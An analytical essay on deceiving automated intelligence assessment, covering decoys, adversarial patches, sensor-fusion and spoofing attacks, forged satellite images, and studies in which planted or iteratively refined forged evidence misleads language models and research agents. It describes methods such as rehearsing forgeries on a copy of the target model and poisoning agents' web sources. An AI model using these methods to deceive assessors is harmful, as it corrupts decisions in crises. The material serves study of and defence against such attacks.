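People tend to stop short of figures like 97%. Zlotnick describes University of Michigan experiments in which subjects judged items of evidence about a possible war one at a time. Their judgements implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, but when asked for a conclusion they typically said 2 to 1. Understating the odds in this way is a mistake when the evidence is genuine, but it offers some accidental protection when the evidence is planted. A program that multiplies the ratios correctly would lack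 that protection.

Sources can also overlap without being copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for this. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors of the same size, with correlation *ρ* between them, they count as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent sources. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent reports, and adding more would never raise the total above 2.

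A common remedy is to tell a language model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which two sources each sent three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. When the errors were independent, three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as three. As the dependence grew, they should have counted as 1.7, then 1.3, and finally 1 when they were copies. On the puzzles with independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they discarded good evidence. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers less accurate when reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. The puzzles stated how dependent the reports were, which a deceiver would hide.

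The CIA trials tried to avoid double counting by counting events instead of reports, so five accounts of one troop movement became a single item. This guards against repeated reports but not against a rival who stages two real events. Stech and Elsässer suggest using consistency as a clue, because a broken sensor or a lying agent produces an isolated anomaly, whereas a coordinated deception should be highly consistent across sensors and over time. An assessor could therefore treat very close agreement as a reason to investigate further, though a deceiver who knows this can add some inconsistencies.

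### When nothing appears

The absence of a warning sign is also evidence, but it is weaker if the rival may be hiding such signs. If the rival hides nothing, seeing a base still full of bombers should lower the estimate from 2% to about 0.4%, since most real preparations would have emptied it. If the rival conceals 70% of the signs, the bombers visibly leave in only 24% of real preparations, and seeing no departure lowers the estimate only to about 1.6%. Concealment also weakens the sign when it does appear: an empty base would then raise the estimate to about 20% instead of 45%, because a larger share of visible dispersals would be innocent. If a single concealment plan covers ten channels, seeing nothing on all ten may be little more informative than seeing nothing on one.

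Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, recommends asking what visible signs an enemy plan would produce, how likely anyone would be to see them, and what follows if nobody did. He found that people are bad at this and tend to overlook missing evidence.

Stech and Elsässer applied that kind of reasoning to the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when American carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet. American radio operators had sent traffic to make it seem that the carriers were still in the south-west Pacific, but Japanese forces had not sighted any there since 17 May. Stech and Elsässer gave an ambush a starting probability of 9%. Adding only the signs of American concealment and deception raised it to more than 85%. They chose their numbers 62 years later, knowing the result, and deliberately selected the most suspicious evidence. The exercise therefore shows that the clues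 were available, but it does not show that a Japanese analyst using the method would have found them.

### Rehearsing on a copy

The arithmetic so far is the same whether the assessor is a person or a program, but it differs if the deceiver can practise on a copy of the program. Suppose each version of a decoy has a 5% chance of fooling the rival's image classifier. A deceiver who puts one untested version on a runway will probably fail, but a deceiver who can first try 50 versions on a copy of the classifier has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and the rival never sees the failures.

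This assumes the trials are independent. If all 50 decoys rely on the same weakness, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure could be much closer to 5%. The success must also be repeatable. A language model that gives different answers about the same document might accept a forgery once by luck and reject it during the crisis.

The other assumption is that the copy responds as the real system would, but models can react very differently to the same trick. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that using three identical reprints of an invented claim instead of one raised acceptance from 6% to 71% in the small model Llama 3.2 but made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a decoy that fools the copy has only an even chance of fooling the real system, the deceiver's overall chance of success falls from 92% to 46%, which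 is still about nine times the chance of an unrehearsed attempt.

### Guessing how often the rival deceives

The weakest number in the example is the 10%. The assessor has to guess how often the rival plants the indicator, and the answer depends heavily on the guess:

| Assumed share of quiet periods in which the rival plants the indicator | Probability of attack after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
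| 1% | 35% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% |

Two states might have only a handful of serious crises in a century, so an assessor can't tell from history whether 1% or 10% of warning signs are planted. Guessing too low makes a false alarm more likely, and guessing too high makes the assessor more likely to dismiss a real threat.

At the bottom of the table, the evidence hardly changes the estimate, which is almost back at the original 2%. Heuer described the same effect in people. He argued that being more alert to deception often just makes analysts sceptical of all evidence, which leaves them with their preconceptions. They are also likely to dismiss the wrong items, since evidence usually looks planted when it doesn't fit what they already believe. Once analysts assume deception, he added, almost nothing can prove them wrong. He cites research by Barton Whaley on ten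 cases in which military plans reached an enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five of the fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones. Ten cases are very few, but they suggest that being suspicious doesn't ensure that people reject the right evidence.

The prior is also a guess. In the CIA's replay of the Cuban missile crisis, analysts started with odds of ten to one against strategic missiles. The evidence moved the odds to three to one against by mid-September 1962 and to even by the end of the first week of October, shortly before an American spy plane photographed the missiles. Zlotnick conceded that with so few separate events to count, the starting odds could easily dominate the result. He thought the change in the odds was perhaps more useful to a policymaker than the final figure.

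The deceiver also chooses how often to plant evidence, and can change that rate as soon as the assessor has estimated it. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) describes models in which a deceiver weighs the chance of leaking signs of the deception before deciding what to send. In the "cry wolf" tactic that Heuer describes, a state provokes several alerts when it has no plan to attack, so that its opponent takes the next alert less seriously. In the worked example, a rival that has staged dispersals in 10% of quiet periods can later disperse its bombers for a real attack and raise the estimated chance of an attack only to 12%. Staged dispersals that would have been misleading deception against a trusting assessor work as ambiguity-increasing deception against a wary one, with no extra effort from the deceiver.

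### Explanations built to mislead

Applying Bayes' rule also requires a list of possible explanations, and a deceiver can try to influence which of them looks best. Pareschi's *Analytic Abduction* (July 2026), a paper on how people and AI systems should settle on an explanation together, describes ways to do this. In mimicry, the deceiver copies another actor's known behavior, and the assessor responds to the wrong party. In obfuscation, the deceiver makes the evidence fit every coherent explanation badly, so the assessor never reaches a conclusion.

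Pareschi considers "misdirection by overcommitment" the most serious pattern. The deceiver works out which wrong explanation the assessor is likely to accept anyway and supplies evidence for it, as the Allies did before the Normandy landings. Language models may have a similar weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already treat as plausible.

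Pareschi proposes that an assessor accept an explanation only if it scores above a threshold and beats every incompatible explanation by a margin that grows with the stakes. In his worked example, intruders enter a network through a supplier's software update, lie dormant for about ninety days, then steal credentials and data. A program scores the explanation "sophisticated criminals" at 0.832, "a patient state intelligence service" at 0.812, and "a state imitating criminals" at 0.799. All three pass the threshold of 0.75. The criminal explanation, which Pareschi treats as wrong, scores highest, but its lead of 0.020 is far below the required 0.10. The program therefore accepts none of them and lists the evidence that would separate them, such as whether the intruders ever try to make money from their access. Pareschi made up the scenario and many of the inputs, so the example illustrates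 the rule but does not show how often it would catch a real deceiver.

The rule is weak against obfuscation, because the obfuscator wants the assessor to withhold judgement. A deceiver who knows the required margin can also try to fake enough evidence to exceed it, and could rehearse this on a copy of the assessment system. Pareschi accepts that no framework can fully neutralise an adversary who has modelled it. While judgement is suspended, he favours steps that make sense under every remaining explanation. A government looking at an empty bomber base, for example, might send another reconnaissance aircraft but not yet disperse its own missiles.

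## Decoys and false sensor signals

In the bomber example, the staged dispersal was assumed to register as a real one. In practice, dummy aircraft have to fool the sensor, the software and usually a person. Reports of someone "fooling AI" often leave it unclear which of these was fooled.

### How a classifier decides

An image classifier converts a picture into numbers and uses layers of calculation to produce a score for each kind of object it was trained to recognise. A detector searches a whole scene, draws a box around each candidate object and reports those whose scores pass a set threshold. The software learns these calculations from labelled examples, keeping whatever patterns help it get the labels right, and these may not be the patterns its designers intended. A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a hypothetical model trained only on images of grey warships and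 black, blue or green container ships. The model could learn to separate them by hull colour, and it would then classify a destroyer painted blue as a container ship.

Synthetic-aperture radar builds an image from the echoes that a moving antenna collects, and it works at night and in any weather. Smooth metal and right angles show up as bright spots, and software usually treats the image as a greyscale photograph. People find these images hard to read. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, think this makes them an attractive target for deception, because the victim probably relies on an algorithm and the trick doesn't have to look natural to people.

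A decoy has the features that a classifier associates with a real target. Signature alteration changes a real object's features, for example by masking its heat or changing how it reflects radar, so that the classifier gives it a lower score or labels it as something else. To make an adversarial example, an attacker calculates which changes to the input would move the classifier's score most, even if those changes mean nothing to a person. In one case, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle.

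### Hiding from the software

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examines whether such tricks would matter in a war. In its vignette, "Blue" (the US military) searches for a valuable "Red" asset using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI analyzes all three because people can look at only a small share of the data. A fusion system combines the results, and a person reviews what the software reports. Red can either hide the asset or swamp Blue with decoys, but the study tested only hiding.

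For the main field test, the researchers gave Red complete knowledge of Blue's models to find the best result Red could achieve. When they added adversarial patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero in all three models. They then printed patterns, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. Above about 100 feet the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers estimated that Red would need patterns the size of a football field at realistic surveillance distances. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that simpler methods are often cheaper and work better.

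Their test of voice recognition supports the second point. The software identified 82% of speakers correctly. Carefully calculated adversarial noise reduced that to 70%, but ordinary static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%.

Full access to the model gave attackers only a modest advantage. In a separate experiment on small pictures of everyday objects, an attacker with full access cut a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who had to guess at both the design and the training data still cut it to 18%. This is encouraging for a deceiver who can rehearse only on an imperfect copy, but the researchers suspect that a good copy was unusually easy to build because the pictures were so uniform.

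A RAND study calculated that even if a pattern on a moving vehicle worked 99% of the time, software watching video at 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This reassuring calculation looks weak because it assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the software in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

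Tests from 2026 broadly agree with RAND about distance but are less reassuring at close range. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patterns on and around real cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 metres. The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. A car that normally scored 0.9 would then score between 0.18, a clear miss, and 0.67, which many detectors would still report. The attackers again had full access, and the detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018. Patterns placed around the car worked best on the computer but did worse outdoors than patterns on the roof, so a deceiver who tested only on a computer would have picked the wrong design. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to train aerial detectors to resist such attacks, found one printed pattern nearly as effective as its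 digital original.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested decals on model cars, photographed to imitate views from roughly 20 to 50 metres. None of 21 attempts worked. This doesn't show that the decals were useless, because with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as 13%, and their simulation had predicted about 12%. In simulations against another type of model, success fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to under 4% at 50–63 metres. They also found that an ordinary object of the same size accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the decals' apparent success against detectors, so studies that leave out this comparison may overstate the effect of the pattern itself.

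Nobody had publicly demonstrated a physical adversarial attack on radar-image classifiers when Lemeire and colleagues wrote in late 2025. In their simulation, four metal reflectors fooled a classifier 69% of the time even though the attacker didn't know the radar's viewing angle. In an earlier RAND study, simulated reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's accuracy score from 57 to 32, but retraining it on examples with reflectors brought the score back to 56. The defender has to notice the trick before retraining against it, and a successful hiding attack leaves no sign of itself on the screen.

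None of this is much evidence about decoys. A deceiver who wants to cause a false alarm needs the software to detect something that isn't there, and a dummy with a bomber's outline can cause that without relying on any flaw in the software. Distance blurs out adversarial patterns, but it helps decoys by hiding the seams and missing rivets that would give them away. Zhang and colleagues left decoys to future work, though they pointed out that every decoy the defender recognises becomes an example to train on.

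### What the decoys fooled in Ukraine and Iran

Some wartime decoys produce the same sensor reading as the real weapon. Russia's Gerbera drones carry reflectors that make them look on radar like the larger, armed Shahed, according to CEPA, a research institute in Washington. *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reported that in November 2024 unarmed decoys made up more than half the drones Russia was sending, and that they appeared on Ukrainian radar as the same blip as armed ones. The Kyiv region spent 20 hours of one weekend under air alert. Software might do better than people at telling the drones apart. An analyst quoted by CEPA thinks AI could eventually do this by combining their size, motor sound and flight pattern.

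The United States has used the same principle against Iran. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage that is the clearest evidence yet of American air-launched decoys in the war. These small missiles imitate aircraft on radar. The wreckage doesn't show whether Iran's air defences mistook them for aircraft.

Russia has also tried to deceive software directly. In 2023 it began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. US Central Command's chief technology officer later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with a stored image, according to TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. TWZ's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggests that heat-suppressing paint on Black Sea Fleet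 warships probably had the same purpose. By June 2026 Russian vehicles had vivid stripes meant to confuse Ukraine's AI-assisted drones. Todd Humphreys, quoted in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), says the stripes make a vehicle unlike anything in the classifier's training images. He expects any particular paint scheme to work only until the other side retrains the classifier on thousands of pictures of it. These cases show what Russia was trying to do, but they don't include a count of missiles or drones that missed as a result.

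The decoy that most clearly succeeded fooled people. In January 2026 a Russian drone struck a full-scale model of an F-16 at Ukraine's Kanatove airfield, and the Russian unit confirmed that the target was a decoy, according to SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield*. UNITED24 Media says the drone reportedly had a satellite link that let its operators steer it in real time, so a person was probably watching until it hit.

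Evidence from Iran is much poorer. *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, claims that American strikes hit decoys and empty crates, but Iran would want people to believe this whether or not it happened. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* and Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* both found that viral "satellite" pictures of aircraft Iran had supposedly painted on the ground as decoys were AI-generated. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports former officials saying that the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed. That doesn't rule out successful decoys, because a system that labels a convincing dummy launcher as a launcher is also performing as programmed. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a decoy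 fooling Maven.

### False positions

Faking a ship's position can be cheaper than building a decoy ship. Large vessels broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System, which exists mainly to prevent collisions. The messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a deceiver can transmit the track of a ship that isn't there or send false reports to the websites that collect this data.

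Satellite navigation is vulnerable to a related deception. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint signals from several satellites, and a stronger counterfeit signal can change the result. A ship with a deceived receiver then unintentionally broadcasts the wrong position, so one false signal corrupts both the ship's navigation and others' tracking of it.

In June 2021, tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate heading for Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both still in port at Odesa. A few days later Defender did sail past Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots. Software that watches for unusual ship movements would have been right to flag the false track, since two NATO warships approaching Sevastopol would have been alarming, but it would have been wrong to treat a radio message about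 a ship as an observation of the ship.

### Whether several sensors catch the trick

The webcams in Odesa are a simple case of one source exposing another. Fixed dummies in Ukraine show how much a decoy must imitate when the other side has several kinds of sensor. To pass as a Patriot air-defence battery, a decoy needs the right outline and shadows for a camera, warm generators for a heat sensor, metallic echoes for imaging radar, and radar transmissions for anyone intercepting signals. It also needs a routine, and Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes Ukrainian crews who stay near their decoys, move the fake radar and launchers around, and tend them after a strike so that the Russians believe they hit something.

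The dummy may take fewer resources than the rest of the deception, which also ties up crews, vehicles and transmitters and needs someone with the authority to commit them. Faking the dispersal of a whole bomber regiment would require such crews and equipment at several airfields at once. A deceiver may still think this worthwhile, and one who plans well will expect the enemy to cross-check. Under the NATO doctrine that Ryan and Singer summarise, planners should make sure the enemy's own sensors can confirm the false story in time.

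RAND's researchers thought sensor fusion would probably defeat adversarial examples, because a printed pattern that fools a camera does nothing to a radar. They described such attacks as limited to one type of sensor, but research on self-driving cars had already produced attacks on several types at once. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), one team used 3D-printed objects to fool a camera and a laser scanner together in 2021, and another attacked a camera, a laser scanner and a radar with a single object in 2024.

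How much protection fusion gives also depends on the rule for combining reports. Suppose that a decoy has a 30% chance of fooling each of three sensors, that a real force has a 30% chance of escaping each one, and that the sensors err independently. These figures are illustrative:

| Rule for reporting a force | Chance of accepting the decoy | Chance of missing the real force |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 66% | 3% |
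| Two of the three must agree | 22% | 22% |
| All three must agree | 3% | 66% |

Requiring more sensors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real threat, and requiring fewer does the reverse. A rival who knows the rule can use it to decide whether to fake a threat or hide one. Voting can even help the deceiver. If a decoy fools each of three sensors 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a rule that requires two of them to agree accepts the decoy 65% of the time. If one deceiver coordinates all the false signatures, the errors are no longer independent, and agreement between the sensors adds little evidence that the threat is real.

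Fusion software seldom takes a simple vote like this, and it may rely heavily on one sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, simulated attacks on five programs that combine a car's camera with its radar. Moderate interference with the camera alone badly damaged the combined result. Interference with the radar did less, partly because the programs filter radar readings and give them less weight. Presumably the same filtering limits how far accurate radar data can correct for a corrupted camera image.

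Deceivers can also attack the matching of reports to objects, as Geist and Blumenthal expected. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack on detectors that pair ordinary and infrared images. The attack makes objects line up wrongly between the two. The opposite approach is to make false cues line up perfectly. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, proposes giving a camera and a laser scanner false signs of the same nonexistent object. Because the two sensors agree, the cross-check makes the error more convincing, and the system reports a "phantom" with high confidence.

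Sensor fusion can also fail without a deceiver. In 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser scanner killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Zhang and colleagues recount that in the last 5.6 seconds, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict in time that she would cross the car's path. A decoy that kept changing its apparent type might cause the same failure in a military system with this design. As a remedy, RAND suggests software that keeps tracking an object even when its label changes.

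These driving experiments cover short distances and last a few seconds. An intelligence service watching an airfield may have hours and can send another aircraft to look from a different angle, so fooling it with a decoy is harder than the road tests suggest.

### From a false object to a false warning

A decoy that fools every sensor can make a rival believe bombers are on a runway, but the rival must still judge what they are for. There is little evidence on how planted signals affect that judgement, and little of it involves software.

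The best recent case comes from the days before the attack on Iran in February 2026. American warplanes stood in plain view in southern Israel to draw Iran's attention while Israeli jets prepared to leave from a base in the north, according to Michigan Public (2026). On the last night, Israeli generals kept their cars out of their usual spaces at military headquarters in case Iranian spotters were looking for clues. Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* probably describes the same operation, with inflatable aircraft and staged movements of armoured vehicles, while President Trump's public statements suggested that negotiations were progressing.

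The parked warplanes were real, so a classifier that labelled them correctly would have helped the deception. Both accounts describe attempts to mislead human analysts and spotters, and neither mentions Iranian software. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day, which is consistent with the leadership not expecting an attack that night. But Trump's statements may have done more than the parked warplanes to create that impression.

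Ideas about how a rival might deceive an automated warning system are still mostly theoretical. In 2020, Jacob Simpson argued in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, that such a system might treat a sudden rise in military transport flights as a sign of attack. An air force that learned how many flights would trigger a warning could stay just below that number. It could also increase its daily flights slowly over a long period, until the software classified the higher level as normal. Because all the flights would be real, checking radar data against camera images would not reveal the deception.

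China may be buying software of roughly this kind. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related products. Some were for tools that would forecast political tensions from news, social media and business data, and map events using location data from commercial suppliers, among other sources. If those suppliers include ship-tracking companies, a false track could enter a national assessment without deceiving any Chinese sensor. The report recommends that the United States invest in deceiving China's surveillance, but also warns that relying on AI to interpret events could make escalation harder to control. The recommendation and the warning may conflict, because decoy ships that protect an American fleet from missiles in a war could cause a Chinese warning system to overcount American warships in a crisis.

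## Fabricated images, documents and reports

Fabricated media need only a way into the files that the rival's software reads, whereas a decoy ship has to be at sea before a radar can detect it.

### How forgeries get in

Fabricated material can enter an assessment system most easily through open sources. Maven's include social media and data brokers' records, according to the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. Such feeds are valuable because they are large, and one post among millions may show a missile convoy leaving its base. Nobody knows beforehand which post that will be, so the system has to process all of them, including fabricated ones.

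Deep-research agents are programs that split a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested such agents on 176 questions. Pages that ordinary users can write made up 17–23% of the addresses that three open agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research. On many topics, including finance and medicine, the agents relied on a small number of these pages. If the same is true of military topics, a forger may need to plant only a few pages.

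Trusted suppliers can also pass on forgeries without knowing it. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), an article from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), traces AI-generated pictures of Iran to an Iranian photo agency called SalamPix. The French agency Abaca Press passed them from SalamPix to larger agencies, which supplied Der Spiegel and the Dutch branch of RTL. DW had used SalamPix pictures too. The Dutch agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs from its database because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. German law generally lets publishers rely on what established agencies send them, and software that gives agency pictures a high reliability score would rely on them in the same way.

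A state can also leave a forged order where it expects a rival's hackers to find it. Secrecy helps the forger because nobody expects other sources to confirm a secret order. If the forger has taken over a real official's account, the forgery also comes from the correct address. An AI analyst working through thousands of stolen files may reduce the order to one line of a summary, leaving out an unusual stamp or clumsy phrase that could have made a human reader suspicious.

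### Satellite images

Early in the 2026 war, the Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The post drew more than 950,000 views. DW's *Fact check* (2026) on satellite imagery found that the "before" picture was a February 2025 Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain. An AI tool had produced the "after" picture from it. An AFP report in Dawn also identified the "after" picture as an altered Google Earth image, and AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reported that Google's detection tool found the company's watermark in it.

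Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, though not the damage in the fake. Missiles had also struck the base in Qatar where the radar supposedly stood. An AI analyst that checked the picture against other reports would therefore have found plenty of evidence that Iran had struck an American base, but none of it would have shown whether the radar was destroyed. That detail would matter to a government judging how well the United States could still detect incoming missiles. American officers could have asked staff at the base, but a third country might have had only the pictures.

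Similarly, Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodied backpack and linked it to the real strike on the school in Minab, according to PolitiFact.

Forgers also use the names of real suppliers. An account on X posted pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar under the logo of MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images. MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had warned in February that any X account in its name was fake. DW's fact-checkers noticed that the smoke plumes in one picture were nearly identical, which suggested that someone had copied one plume several times. They also noted that many commercial satellite companies had restricted public access to detailed images during the war to keep them from being used for targeting. This left fewer genuine pictures to compare with the fakes, which is a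 smaller problem for a government with its own satellites than for one that buys its pictures.

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a real place, type a description and get a satellite-style picture of it. The tool refused none of the requests made by Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, which included a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) describes how its reporters easily made a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear forces, describes adding a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one.

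Google replied that it blocked harmful topics and that every picture carried its SynthID watermark, a hidden pattern that its other tools can detect. Korda writes that researchers quickly disproved the watermark claim, and that few people who see a startling picture would check it anyway. Google withdrew the feature after a day. In a statement quoted by Schenck (2026) in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, Google acknowledged that "people uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world" and promised stronger safeguards before the feature returned.

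The withdrawal probably makes little difference to a hostile state, which has its own satellite pictures and can run an image generator that adds no watermark. Korda doubts that fake satellite images alone will start wars or influence targeting, and expects panic, confusion and swings in public opinion instead. That seems right for governments that can photograph the same place again within hours, but less so if a crisis leaves no time for a second picture or a frightened public pushes leaders to act. Such fakes also make genuine pictures easier to deny, as Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*.

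### Cloned voices and invented experts

Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, has said that his staff have encountered AI hoaxes, according to InternetUA's summary of Tucker (2026), *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. The summary also describes synthetic voices, cloned faces and false identities that can fool professionals. Bradley's staff evidently recognised the hoaxes, so his statement is better evidence that such deception is attempted than that it succeeds.

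A cloned voice could be most useful for deceiving an AI analyst when it is used in an intercepted call. Software usually turns speech into text before a language model processes it, and the transcript of a cloned general looks the same as the transcript of a real one. The transcript omits any unnatural breathing or background noise, so the language model can't use these clues to detect the fake unless another program has checked the audio.

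An invented expert can't be compared with a real person. A forger can quote a made-up retired missile engineer who explains that a certain fuel delivery always comes before a launch. Finding no trace of the engineer proves little, because many real specialists in secret work have no public profile. The forger can also write a fake biography page for searchers to find.

### The MisBelief experiment

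*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this kind of evidence sways a language model. Its test, MisBelief, contains 4,800 false claims on eight subjects, including health, technology and sports. GPT-4.1 wrote the claims by distorting genuine news articles. A third are blatant falsehoods, and a third mix accurate context with invented details. The hardest third stay close to the original article but change its conclusion by slightly altering the logic or leaving out a piece of context.

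GPT-4.1 then invented supporting evidence in three roles. A "planner" drafted several items for each claim, a "reviewer" looked for conflicts with widely known facts, and a "refiner" rewrote the items to remove those conflicts while keeping the misleading point. The last two steps could repeat for several rounds. This process applies the rehearsal strategy from the bomber example to text, with one model standing in for the target.

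Seven models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without the evidence. GPT-5, the most advanced of them, gave these average scores:

| What GPT-5 read | Blatant falsehoods | Mixed claims | Subtle distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| The claim with unrefined evidence | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| The claim with evidence after one round | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
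| The claim with evidence after three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

The first drafts barely raised GPT-5's score, and on the subtler claims they lowered it slightly. One round of rewriting produced most of the effect. A single refined item raised the score by 85.4%, so the forger did not need several documents that supported each other.

Across the models, belief in the false claims rose by 93% on average. Percentages are awkward on a scale that starts at 1, so the change in points is probably more informative. GPT-5 moved about two of a possible four points on the hardest claims. Wan and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are no safer. GPT-5 did move further than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo on those claims, but it also started lower and ended slightly lower, at 3.91 against 4.07. Wan and colleagues also found that Qwen-turbo's scores were 23.1% higher with step-by-step reasoning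 than without it. They suspect that reasoning helps a model draw conclusions from evidence, which is a drawback when someone has fabricated consistent evidence.

The researchers also asked for advice on 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, before and after supplying the evidence. The evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions. The paper's introduction describes these changes as cautious advice becoming riskier, for example from waiting for confirmation to acting at once, but its detailed results say only that this happened "frequently". The share that became riskier may be below 29%. In a crisis, a government would most want to avoid a change from waiting to acting. However, advice about vaccines is only loosely comparable to advice about missiles.

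The models judged claims from news stories using only the text supplied, whereas an intelligence service can task a satellite or ask an agent. GPT-5 is also several versions old. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, which suggests that a person reading the same file would often have been misled too. But the experts rated the evidence while the models rated the claims, so the two results don't show whether people or models are easier to fool.

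All 4,800 claims in the experiment were false, so a model that distrusted everything would have scored best. But under Bayes' rule, an assessor who receives credible evidence for a claim should believe it more, unless there is some reason to think a rival planted the evidence. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a gullible model from one that responds sensibly to evidence.

### What newer models do with a false document

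*DRNOISE* (2026) comes closer to an analyst's work because the models had to search for their evidence. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent could work out the right answer from either of two chains of ordinary records, such as rosters, ledgers and audit logs, but no single record stated it. The researchers then added one plausible document that directly stated a wrong answer, and left all the accurate records in place.

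GPT-5.4 answered 81.7% of the tasks correctly without the false document and 15.7% with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96.3% to 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. Most of the new errors were the planted answer, which GPT-5.4 gave in 80.4% of the tasks it had solved without the false document. GPT-5.4 lost 48 percentage points instead of 66 when it ran in different research software, so the software around a model makes some difference. Telling agents to verify their answers helped only partly.

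The design favours the forger, because the false answer was the only one an agent could read directly. But real intelligence often has the same imbalance. An accurate explanation for an empty bomber base might have to be pieced together from maintenance logs, fuel orders and last year's exercise calendar, while a forged memo can state in one sentence that the regiment is preparing to strike.

These results weaken the argument that AI is harder to deceive because it can consult more sources, since more sources help only if the software compares the forgery with them. The agents often retrieved accurate records and still gave the planted answer. Those that adopted it tended to search less, and some kept it even after their searches had returned records that refuted it.

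A model that can recognise a forgery may still rely on it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) built 5,933 misleading items that language models consistently classed as misleading when asked to check them, but research agents could still adopt the items' false conclusions in their final reports. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models carrying out simulated tasks acted on false notices that they had explicitly said they distrusted. The test didn't distinguish actions with a warning from those without, so some models may have warned the user. In a crisis, a situation-assessment system might mark a forged order as doubtful and still recommend raising the alert level.

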